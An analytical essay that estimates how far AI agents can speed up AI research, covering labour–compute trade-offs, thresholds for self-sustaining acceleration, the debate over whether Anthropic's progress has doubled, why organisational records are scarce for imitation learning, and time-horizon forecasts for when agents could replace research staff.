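Making staff faster helps research more than adding the same amount of labour through extra copies of them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets Anthropic's 4x estimate as meaning that agents help as much as if all technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends as long as before in meetings falls short of that. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's agents were that useful.

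Working in parallel also causes losses through duplicated work, coordination and shared blind spots. Whitfill and Wu model these losses by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1, but they don't estimate λ. If it were 0.5, ten times the effort would bring only 3.2 times the progress.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how many more copies of an agent would match a given improvement in its capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to having about 16% to 35% more copies. This figure combines two studies that covered different tasks and models, so it may be quite wrong for today's agents.

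*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a related distinction, using a model that divides research into tasks that can't easily substitute for one another, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency produces more AI labour from the same processors, whereas greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must still choose every project, a hundred times as many agents will mostly wait for them to decide. Agents that can choose projects remove that delay. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it may overstate the benefit of either kind of improvement.

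### A company with a week to do a year's research

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a company with fewer researchers than today's laboratories and far less time, but the same total computing power. They use this comparison because nobody has seen a laboratory with vastly more labour. Most people would expect the slow company to make much less progress. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that they should then expect a company with a very large number of fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more. Someone who thinks the slow company would do almost as well as a normal one should expect automation to add little.

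For example, the slow company could have one week with 500 million processors, a normal company one year with 10 million, and the automated company 50 years of working time with 200,000. Each would use about 10 million processor-years. The automated company's 50 years of work would fit into one calendar year because its researchers think 50 times as fast.

The argument is useful against the view that labour hardly matters because progress comes entirely from computing power. Anyone who holds that view would have to accept that the slow company could manage with a few people for a week.

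But a large loss from having less labour doesn't imply a large gain from having more. With a at 0.5, the production function gives these results:

| Elasticity | Output with a tenth of the labour | Output with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18x | 1.8x |
| 1 | 0.32x | 3.2x |
| 2 | 0.43x | 4.3x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the slow company loses the most and the automated company gains the least, because neither labour nor computing power is much use without the other. At an elasticity of 2, the slow company loses less and the automated company gains more. So the argument works if people disagree about labour's importance (the weight a), but it can mislead them if they disagree about the elasticity.

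Companies choose how much to spend on staff and processors, and if they need both in a certain ratio, they will try to stay close to it. This answers a possible objection that a low elasticity would require a strange coincidence, with today's laboratories just at the point where extra labour stops helping.

The comparison also includes losses unrelated to a lack of researchers. Fifty times as many processors can't finish a training run in a fiftieth of the time, because they have to exchange data. A company used to working with 10 million processors for a year would also have to spend part of its only week learning to use 500 million. An automated company would have to adapt to unfamiliar conditions too, but it would have plenty of time.

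A fairer version would give both companies the same processors for a year, but let the slow company's researchers work for only one week of it. Training runs would take as long as usual, and only human time would be scarce. The answer would still be a guess, but it would be about the effect of labour.

### When faster research leads to still faster research

Even if ten times the labour brought only three times the progress, that progress could produce better agents, which would add more labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could lead to what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more staff or training computation from outside. Agents that match human researchers at equal cost would not necessarily start one, because the agents may not improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

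In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research inputs grow. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while staff and processors also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score.
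- The response of research effort to capability is how much more effective research becomes with each extra point.

The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15% per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the older model gave engineers no clear benefit and use the 4x gain from Anthropic's poll for recent models. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

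The true figure may be even lower. The 4x estimate is probably too high, and it covers only people's productivity, while research effort also includes computing power. If labour has a weight of 0.5 and the elasticity is 1, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort, an increase of about 4% per point. Anthropic's later poll figure of 12x would be just enough to reach the threshold if it applied to the same 16 points and to research effort as a whole, but the models behind that poll figure presumably score higher than Opus 4.8.

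Other assumptions would reverse the conclusion. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. If the first eight points brought nothing and the last eight brought all of the 4x gain, the recent gain would be 19% per point. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if used instead of the threefold figure. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

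A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop after a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the computation, and agents can improve only one. Even if they eliminate all the computation in that process, training still needs half as much as before. Some improvements have natural limits. If a program uses half of a processor's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency on that machine. Other improvements may help only larger models, so companies would need more training computation to benefit from them.

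Agents may also get better at optimising code and scoring well on benchmarks without getting much better at other work. In that case, AI research could speed up greatly with little effect on the rest of the economy. But if better models bring in more revenue, companies can buy more processors and data, which could remove some of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues left this feedback loop out of their calculation, partly because it would work more slowly.

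### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

AI can speed up a laboratory's research without creating a self-sustaining loop, and the companies say it is already doing so. The size of the speed-up is disputed even for Anthropic, which has published the most about it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. It also found that AI had not doubled the pace of progress in the sustained way its policy requires. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites later estimates of at least 1.5x from the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

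Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but the company was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

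METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR's separate estimate of 1.9x doesn't establish whether the rate has doubled, because its confidence interval extends well below and above 2.

If the rate has doubled, algorithms must have improved much more than twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If computing power still only triples each year, as METR's finding on training computation suggests, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is as much as they normally improve in three years. If *a* is 0.5, ten times the labour would be enough to achieve this with an elasticity of 1, but no amount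 of labour would be enough with an elasticity of 0.5. This is evidence against the lowest elasticities, but it is weak because METR measured benchmark scores rather than algorithms, and AI probably didn't cause all of the acceleration.

Sceptics doubt that the scores show a real acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4x, when it includes other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR considered whether the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or whether Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

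Much of the disagreement comes from Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's unusually large jump in score, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores higher than Epoch AI's. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used a Claude model to adjust Mythos Preview's score for comparison with public results. On this reading, some of the jump comes from how Anthropic measured it. The model may also have scored higher because it was larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again once Anthropic's use of computing power returns to its usual trend.

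Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they continued to improve at the faster rate. METR's data included three such models, which finished training between July and October. But outsiders can't test them, and Anthropic calculated their scores on its own version of the index.

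### What researchers report about bottlenecks

AI researchers have named different limits at different times. In Owen's 2024 interviews, researchers expected agents to struggle with reasoning, original ideas and reliability. Most also predicted that agents able to solve the engineering benchmarks of the time would significantly accelerate AI research.

In interviews and data at Anthropic in 2026, METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It considered algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, because it changed its view of several bottlenecks as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, whose response ETV Bharat reproduces, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make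 the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Agents also compete with experiments for processors. If OpenAI uses a growing share of its research computing to run coding agents, less is left for testing the code they write. A laboratory that increases the share of its processors running agents from 1% to 30% keeps about 71% of its previous capacity for experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a = 0.5, ten times the labour would then multiply output by only 1.3, compared with 1.8 if the agents ran on additional processors.

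## Why records of individual work are easier to obtain than records of whole organisations

One way to teach AI agents to do research work is to show them recorded examples of people doing it. A laboratory can find millions of examples of engineers fixing programs, but very few of a laboratory choosing its research for the next five years and then dealing with the results. If agents depend on such examples, they could learn to do an employee's job long before they learn to run a research organisation.

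### Copying what people did

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce what people did in recorded situations. Take an engineer who restarts failed training runs:

1. The laboratory records the situation she faced, such as an error message, the end of the log and the settings of the run.
2. It records what she did, which might be to halve the amount of data each processor handles at once.
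3. It trains a model on thousands of such pairs, adjusting the model so that her action becomes more probable whenever the model gets her situation.
4. It puts the model to work on runs that she never saw.

During training, the model sees only situations from the record, which are ones a competent engineer got into. Once it is at work, its own actions determine what situation it faces next. If it changes the wrong setting, the run may fail in a way that the engineer never caused and so never had to fix. The model then has no example to copy, so it is more likely to make a second mistake.

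Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result as

J(expert) − J(model) ≲ min(H, εH²)

H is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the chance that the model picks the wrong action in a situation the expert would meet. J is the average total score, with up to one point for each step, so the left side is the score the laboratory loses by using the model instead of the expert. The symbol ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor".

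The square arises because the model can go wrong at any of H steps, each time with a chance of ε, and one mistake can spoil up to H steps. Multiplying the three gives εH². The loss can't exceed H, since the task has only H points to lose. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the average losses are:

| Steps in the task | Steps lost if the model recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
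|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the loss in the middle column and almost quadruples it in the last. Most research falls somewhere between the two columns, because an engineer can rerun a failed job but can't recover a dataset after deleting the only copy.

An obvious remedy is to let the model make mistakes and then ask the expert what to do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, this is no better than learning from recordings of the expert alone. A later paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), gives better results for settings in which the model knows how each action changes the situation. An agent working on a program can come close to knowing this, because it can run the program and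 see what happens. But nobody knows how a laboratory with 1,000 staff would respond to each decision its director might make.

### Many weeks, one history

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people in teams of five and keeps perfect records for ten years, with 50 working weeks in each. The longer and larger the unit of work, the fewer examples the records contain:

| Unit of work | Examples in ten years |
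|---|---|
| One person's week | 500,000 |
| One team's quarter | 8,000 |
| A year-long project by 50 people | 200 |
| An annual plan for the laboratory | 10 |
| The laboratory's history | 1 |

This count is an inference about how many examples exist, and it doesn't show how many a model needs. Ngo made a related argument that developers can collect fewer examples of long tasks, though he was thinking mainly of the cost of training.

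The shortage looks worse because a model needs more recorded performances to imitate a longer task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* puts the model's error rate ε at no more than about |S|/N, where |S| is the number of different situations and N is the number of complete performances on record. If a task becomes ten times as long, the model needs a tenth of the error rate to lose the same share of its steps, and so ten times as many recorded performances. Each performance is also ten times as long, so the archive would have to be 100 times as large.

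That calculation assumes a model that starts out knowing nothing, which is far too pessimistic for a language model, because its training text includes business histories, memoirs and management textbooks. The calculation also counts each organisation's history as a single example, although a history contains thousands of smaller ones, such as budget disputes and hiring decisions. People learn from these smaller examples too, and a laboratory's director may have worked at only three organisations before taking charge of one. The shortage of complete histories therefore rules out learning to run a laboratory by copying thousands of them, but agents may be able to learn in some other way.

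### What the records leave out

Even a complete archive would not show which decisions a model should copy. When an engineer changes a setting, the run works or crashes within the hour, but the results of a research strategy may take years to appear, and by then many other things have changed.

For example, the essay *Is OpenAI OK?* by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asks whether OpenAI lost its research taste when many of its leading researchers left. A company in that position could keep enlarging its existing kind of model and report better results every year, until it missed the next important idea. Gwern thinks a healthy OpenAI and a declining one could look much the same from outside for a long time. OpenAI has since built some of the highest-scoring models in the world, which could mean the worry was wrong or that the damage has yet to appear. Anyone labelling the company's decisions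 from those years as good or bad to train a model would face the same uncertainty.

Records also omit many of the reasons for decisions. Suppose a research lead chooses a sparse attention project over a larger dataset because an infrastructure engineer told her at lunch that the new processors would arrive late. If the minutes record only her choice, a model trained on them may learn to prefer sparse attention rather than to ask when processors will arrive.

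People record failures less often than successes. The contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, but the public list of records contains only the ones that did. Rejected proposals are a harder case because nobody tried them, so there is no outcome to record. If a laboratory accepts 100 proposals out of 1,000, its files can show whether those 100 succeeded but not whether it should have picked others.

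### Public records and paid demonstrations

Programmers have put the full history of millions of projects online, with the date and author of every change. Researchers have published millions of papers, though a paper usually presents the experiment that worked and leaves out the failed ones before it. These records are already a very large supply of examples for training AI to write code or report a result.

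The mailing lists of open-source projects are the best exception to the shortage of organisational records, at least for software. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have argued about proposed changes in public since the 1990s. A model can read the proposal, the objections and the maintainers' decision, and then check whether the change caused trouble later. But the project has no single payroll or shared computing cluster to divide among its members, and much of its work comes from companies that decide in private what their developers will work on.

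Public records of ordinary companies are rare. The best known are the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator released them after investigating the company. Researchers commonly use a version with about half a million messages from some 150 people, most of them senior managers. Enron had around 20,000 employees, so this version covers less than 1% of its staff.

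AI laboratories can pay people to demonstrate their work. Mercor supplies experts and data to AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (2025) that companies don't want to provide data that would help a model automate their business, so the laboratories turn to those companies' former senior employees. A former banker can record herself valuing an imaginary company without her old bank's permission. She can also describe how the bank worked, but only the parts she saw and remembers.

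Work that already exists is harder to sell. According to Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*, Mercor has offered professionals money for material from their old jobs, which may not be legal. The employer usually owns such material. Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack* says that under the terms of Slack, a workplace messaging service, every message belongs to the employer.

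A laboratory can instead record its own staff, as Meta did in 2026. Its Model Capability Initiative collected employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and images of their screens. Meta wanted to teach models to choose from drop-down menus and use keyboard shortcuts, which are among the smallest tasks in office work.

Meta employees could not at first opt out of having their activity recorded to train AI, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It then suspended the programme because staff across the company could have opened the data, which included private conversations and information about people's performance (Straight Arrow, *Private data leaked after Meta tracks employees’ keystrokes to train AI*). The programme was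 still suspended two months later. Meta has not said whether any model was trained on the recordings.

### Buying a company's archive

Records of whole companies are also being sold, mostly from companies that no longer exist. SimpleClosure, which helps startups close down, had handled more than 150 sales of code or workplace data by October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. One founder received about $25,000 for his startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its messages and documents.

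Companies that are still in business can get far more. Newsroom America reports that WIRED saw offers from brokers of between $350,000 and $1.8 million for a company's internal files. Not all companies want to sell. The Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报 reports in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) that Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the records of Warmly, a startup that had just agreed to a takeover. Warmly's founder refused that offer and several similar ones. Even so, the data company Protege handled at least $100 million of data deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

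A laboratory that wants an accountant to demonstrate her work needs only her agreement. Obtaining a whole organisation's records is much harder, as the largest known sale of such records shows. Spirit Airlines, an American budget airline, stopped flying in May 2026, and Google won an auction for its internal data in August with a bid of $10 million. Unions and more than 120 members of Congress objected, a court-appointed privacy reviewer examined the protection of customers' data, and the hearing was moved five times. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a judge approved the sale on 17 November.

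Most reports put the archive at about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) gives much higher numbers from a court filing, including 1.9 billion emails from 91,000 accounts. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) also reports 20.6 million shared documents and calculates that Google is paying about 1.7 cents a message.

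About 17,000 people lost their jobs when Spirit closed. A workforce of that size works 850,000 person-weeks a year, more than the laboratory with 1,000 staff does in ten years. But much of that work took place in aircraft cabins and produced little email. The archive, however large, also covers only one airline, and that airline failed.

HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* explains that the firm removing people's names from Spirit's archive has to preserve the links between emails, support tickets and code changes. A model could then follow a problem from one department to the next, which makes the archive worth more than the same number of unrelated emails. But the sale excludes disciplinary files, union grievances and safety programme data. This protects employees but also removes much of the evidence of how the airline dealt with mistakes and conflict.

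Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* asks whether companies that went out of business are the best to learn from. A company's failure may not matter much for learning individual tasks, since a bankrupt airline can have excellent mechanics. It matters more for learning strategy, because a model that copied all of the management's decisions would also copy the ones that ruined the company. Successful AI laboratories have good reason to keep their records from competitors.

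Nobody outside the industry can tell how useful these archives are because, according to Newsroom America, no company has published a test that compares training on real workplace data with the alternatives. High prices show that buyers expect a benefit, but some of the reported figures come from brokers who want companies to sell.

### Building an organisation out of imitated employees

The shortage of organisational histories would matter little if agents that had each learned one job could work together. Anthropic's founders and staff had mostly learned their own jobs, and the company developed as they worked together, without the founders first studying thousands of AI laboratories. A developer could likewise train agents to imitate research leads, researchers and engineers, and give them those roles. Kence Anderson, who heads the AI vendor AMESA, made a similar case in Fortune (2025).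 He compared a business to a basketball team, in which players practise their own skills but also need defined positions.

Tests of groups partly support this idea. Groups of agents have beaten small human teams on problems with a clear score, but they have also persuaded their best member to abandon a good answer. Nobody has assembled a whole research organisation this way.

Copying good employees one at a time may not produce a good organisation, because practices that work well in one place can fail in another. Mosby's *Why bundles of corporate practices make it hard to change* describes a model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a factory's profit depends on the length of its production runs, its stock, its equipment, the variety of its products and the skills of its workers. Mass production combines long runs with rigid equipment and large stocks, while flexible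 production combines short runs with adaptable equipment and highly skilled workers. Each choice makes the others in its group more profitable, so a factory that mixes the two groups can do worse than one that adopts either in full.

The same could happen at an AI laboratory. Suppose researchers at one laboratory each get a few processors and try dozens of small ideas a week. Leads at another spend a week examining each proposal for a large experiment. Agents that imitated the first laboratory's researchers and the second's leads would produce dozens of small ideas and wait a week for a decision on each, even if every agent did its own job perfectly.

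Some knowledge also belongs to no single employee. Imagine a laboratory that never starts a large training run on a Friday, because an engineer who left years ago noticed that the cooling system often failed at weekends. The researchers now think the infrastructure engineers asked for the rule, and the engineers think the researchers did. Agents that imitated everybody faithfully would keep the rule and so keep protecting the machines. But agents can work at weekends, so a director who reorganised the laboratory around them would probably drop the rule. No employee could have warned her, and no record of one person's work would have contained the reason. People make the same kind of mistake when they reorganise a company, though they usually change fewer things at once.

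### Practice instead of records

Reinforcement learning needs fewer demonstrations than imitation does, because the agent learns from the scores of its own attempts. It also deals with compounding errors more directly, because the agent makes its own mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them.

Much of the trade in old company records now supplies developers who build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where agents practise. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on these gyms, according to Jacobs in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. The article in 科创板日报 describes a useful record as a support ticket about an employee who can't log in to a website, followed by the engineers' Slack discussion of the cause, an email with the solution, and the code change that fixes the fault.

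A developer could recreate the broken website, give an agent the ticket and check whether the employee can log in afterwards. The agent could attempt this a thousand times and might find a better solution than the engineers did. One record would then provide far more training than it would as an example to copy. For work that can be scored quickly and reliably, the number of records therefore matters much less than it would if agents learned only by imitation.

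An annual plan has no such score. Suppose a laboratory's output varies by about 30% from year to year for reasons unrelated to planning, and a better planning method would raise it by 10%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would require about 140 years of results under each method. Those results would also give very little evidence about which of each year's decisions had helped.

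Simulated companies could supply those years much faster. The data company micro1 sells an imitation holding company where agents can practise, and Clubic mentions ready-made worlds from a startup called AfterQuery, including "Big Tech World" and "Finance World". But at $22 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's April study, one simulated year with 100 agents working 2,000 hours each would cost $4.4 million. The 280 years needed to compare two ways of planning would cost more than $1.2 billion. Simulating smaller companies and using cheaper models would reduce the bill, but the developer would then have to show that the results still held for a large laboratory.

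The simulation also has to respond realistically. Its designers decide how colleagues behave, when suppliers are late and which ideas succeed, and agents may learn the designers' rules instead of how a real company works. This is one reason records are still in demand. Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, told Forbes that developers need the "noise" of real environments to test models accurately.

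An AI laboratory is easier to simulate than an airline in one respect, because agents in the simulation can train real models. A simulated laboratory could give 50 agents a small cluster for a month and score the model they produce. That would test many choices about projects and processors against real results. The agents would not learn which ideas still work at a much larger scale, because each test of that needs a large block of processors. They would also get no practice in keeping an organisation healthy over several years unless the simulation ran that long.

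### A laboratory's own logs

The companies most interested in automating AI research already hold detailed records of it, so they don't have to buy the data. Anthropic, for example, used its own records for its automation index and its tests of Claude's judgement.

A laboratory could also fill some of the gaps by having agents try its rejected proposals on a small scale. If it had rejected 900 over several years, trying them all would cost $2.7 million plus computing power, at the $3,000 in model fees allowed for each shadow evaluation. The laboratory would then have outcomes for both the ideas it rejected and the ones it chose, and could train a model to tell good ideas from bad ones. But some trials would fail only because the agents carried them out badly, and an idea that works only in large models would look worthless in a small test.

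An organisation that owns its files can still face obstacles to using them. Meta owned its recordings too, and still had to stop. Employees who know that a model will train on their messages may move sensitive discussions to private calls, and those discussions often explain a decision. Old logs also describe a different kind of organisation. In 2023, Anthropic's engineers wrote nearly all their code by hand, so records from that year show very little about how to manage hundreds of agents. The newest records are the most relevant, but the long-term outcomes of the decisions in them aren't known yet.

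Above all, a laboratory's logs contain only its own history. It could learn more by combining its logs with its rivals', but sharing them would reveal the research methods that each laboratory most wants to protect.

### An employee's job before the organisation's

Agents will probably match individual employees before they can run a research organisation, because employees' work offers more examples, quicker scores and simpler permissions. Nobody knows how long the gap will be. It could be short if agents can apply judgement learned on week-long projects to year-long plans, or long if they have to learn from the results of each laboratory's own strategy, which take years to arrive however fast the agents work. Gwern raises the possibility of the longer gap for companies that replace nearly all their employees. The agents might do every daily task well and still lead the company into decline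 through a series of safe, defensible decisions.

A laboratory that wants to replace most of its staff doesn't need to eliminate the shortage of organisational records. If 100 of 500 people stay, including the research leads, they can keep choosing projects and settling disputes. The shortage is therefore a stronger objection to replacing everyone than to replacing 80% of staff.

However, the laboratory would have to keep the right 100 people, and it may not know who they are. An engineer with an average record might be the only person who remembers why two teams stopped sharing a dataset. The remaining leads will also leave eventually. Many of them learned to judge research by doing it for years in junior jobs, which agents would take first.

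## Estimating when the capability could arrive

Anyone who gives a date for replacement has to turn something measurable, such as agents' success on long tasks, into a claim about a whole organisation. This takes five steps:

1. Choose the test that would show replacement. For the invented laboratory, 100 of the 500 staff would have to keep up its output for two years.
2. Choose an indicator that researchers have measured for long enough to show a trend.
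3. Project the indicator to the level that the test seems to require.
4. Add time for the gap between the indicator and the test, because real research is harder than the tasks behind the trend.
5. Add the delay between the first agents that could pass the test and an organisation that works that way.

A forecaster who stops after the third step has a date for the indicator, not for replacement.

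### From 16 hours to a working year

The usual indicator is METR's 50% time horizon, which was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so an agent that could do a year-long project would need a horizon 125 times that 16 hours, or about seven doublings (2^7 = 128).

Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, compared with seven months on the earlier trend. Seven doublings would take 28 months at the faster rate, ending in July 2028, or 49 months at the slower rate, ending in April 2030.

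A laboratory that wants agents to succeed 80% of the time would have to wait longer. The illustrative agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. That 80% horizon would have to double 9.3 times to reach 2,000 hours, which would happen in April 2029 at the faster rate and August 2031 at the slower one.

Newer results change these dates by only a few months. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If it succeeds half the time, the remaining 5.6 doublings would take until August 2028 on the four-month trend. In June, METR's usual method put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at only 11.3 hours, which would move the date to December 2028.

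Errors in the starting time horizon have little effect on the estimated arrival date because the horizon doubles so quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date by about five months (1.2 doublings). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

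A bigger question is whether the doubling time will stay the same. METR calculated a doubling time of only 89 days for models since 2024, but part of that speed may come from a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

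Anthropic's figures fit that explanation. Its best model's horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, which is 4.5 doublings. Over the next year it doubled three times, or once every four months, to reach 12 hours. Since the second year lies beyond the easy stretch, four months is probably a better estimate of the future doubling time than 89 days.

Progress could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, forecasts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing. Developers can increase a small part of their budget much faster than the whole.

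Other forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling took 4 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together would take 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...), and the horizon would become infinite in July 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports strong disagreement about whether the trend speeds up in this way.

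| Time taken by each doubling from March 2026 | 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 |
| Four months at first, then 10% less each time | December 2027 |
| Four months | July 2028 |
| Four months at first, then 10% more each time | May 2029 |
| Four months until March 2027, then seven | July 2029 |
| Seven months | April 2030 |

### What the projection leaves out

All of these dates extend the trend far beyond anything METR has measured reliably, even with its newer, longer tasks.

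Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target either. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear which horizon would let a company do without its human coders, or whether any finite horizon would. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

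A year-long horizon also describes one agent doing a project that would take one person a year. Replacing 400 people for a year means replacing 800,000 hours of work. If that counted as a single task, it would take another 8.6 doublings, which would not be complete until 2031 even if the horizon doubled every four months. That date is too late if most of the work splits into separate projects. But if agents can do the projects and still can't coordinate them, more doublings may not be enough, however many there are.

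Research judgement has no comparable trend to extend. OpenAI asked its specialists where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage, pre-training, had developed ideas together with the coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agent at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

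Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that it may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. Even if a projection based on programming tasks is right about programming, it could therefore be years too early as an estimate of when AI will be able to choose research projects well.

We can make a rough estimate of the gap between benchmark tasks and real ones from OpenAI's records. Treating its two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks as three-hour and six-hour ones, and fitting METR's formula to the success rates for March (23% and 13%) and October (46% and 35%), gives:

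| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

If these rates continued, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, more than two years later than on the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon would take until about 2046. Agents became much better at tasks they usually failed but hardly more reliable on short ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly argues that the gap between forecasts and real work at 80% success has been growing.

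Seven months of data from one company can't support a twenty-year projection. The 80% figures also rely on extending the curve to tasks shorter than any in the data, and OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder work as the models improved. Even so, a laboratory that needs dependable agents should be wary of dates based on a 50% success rate.

### Projecting the share of automated work

A forecaster could instead use the share of research work that agents lead, which is more directly related to whether AI can replace staff. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If that share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 95% in January 2028.

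But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point and slowly again near the end. Such a curve through 1% and 26% reaches 95% in March 2027. If the February figure was 0.1% instead of 1%, the curve reaches 95% in December 2026. The estimates therefore differ by more than a year, depending on the type of curve and the starting figure, which Anthropic gives only as "less than 1%".

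The series covers six months at one company, which chose the method and used its own model to do the rating. METR's time-horizon measurements cover several years and many developers. Even if the share reached 95%, people would still supervise that work and do the rest.

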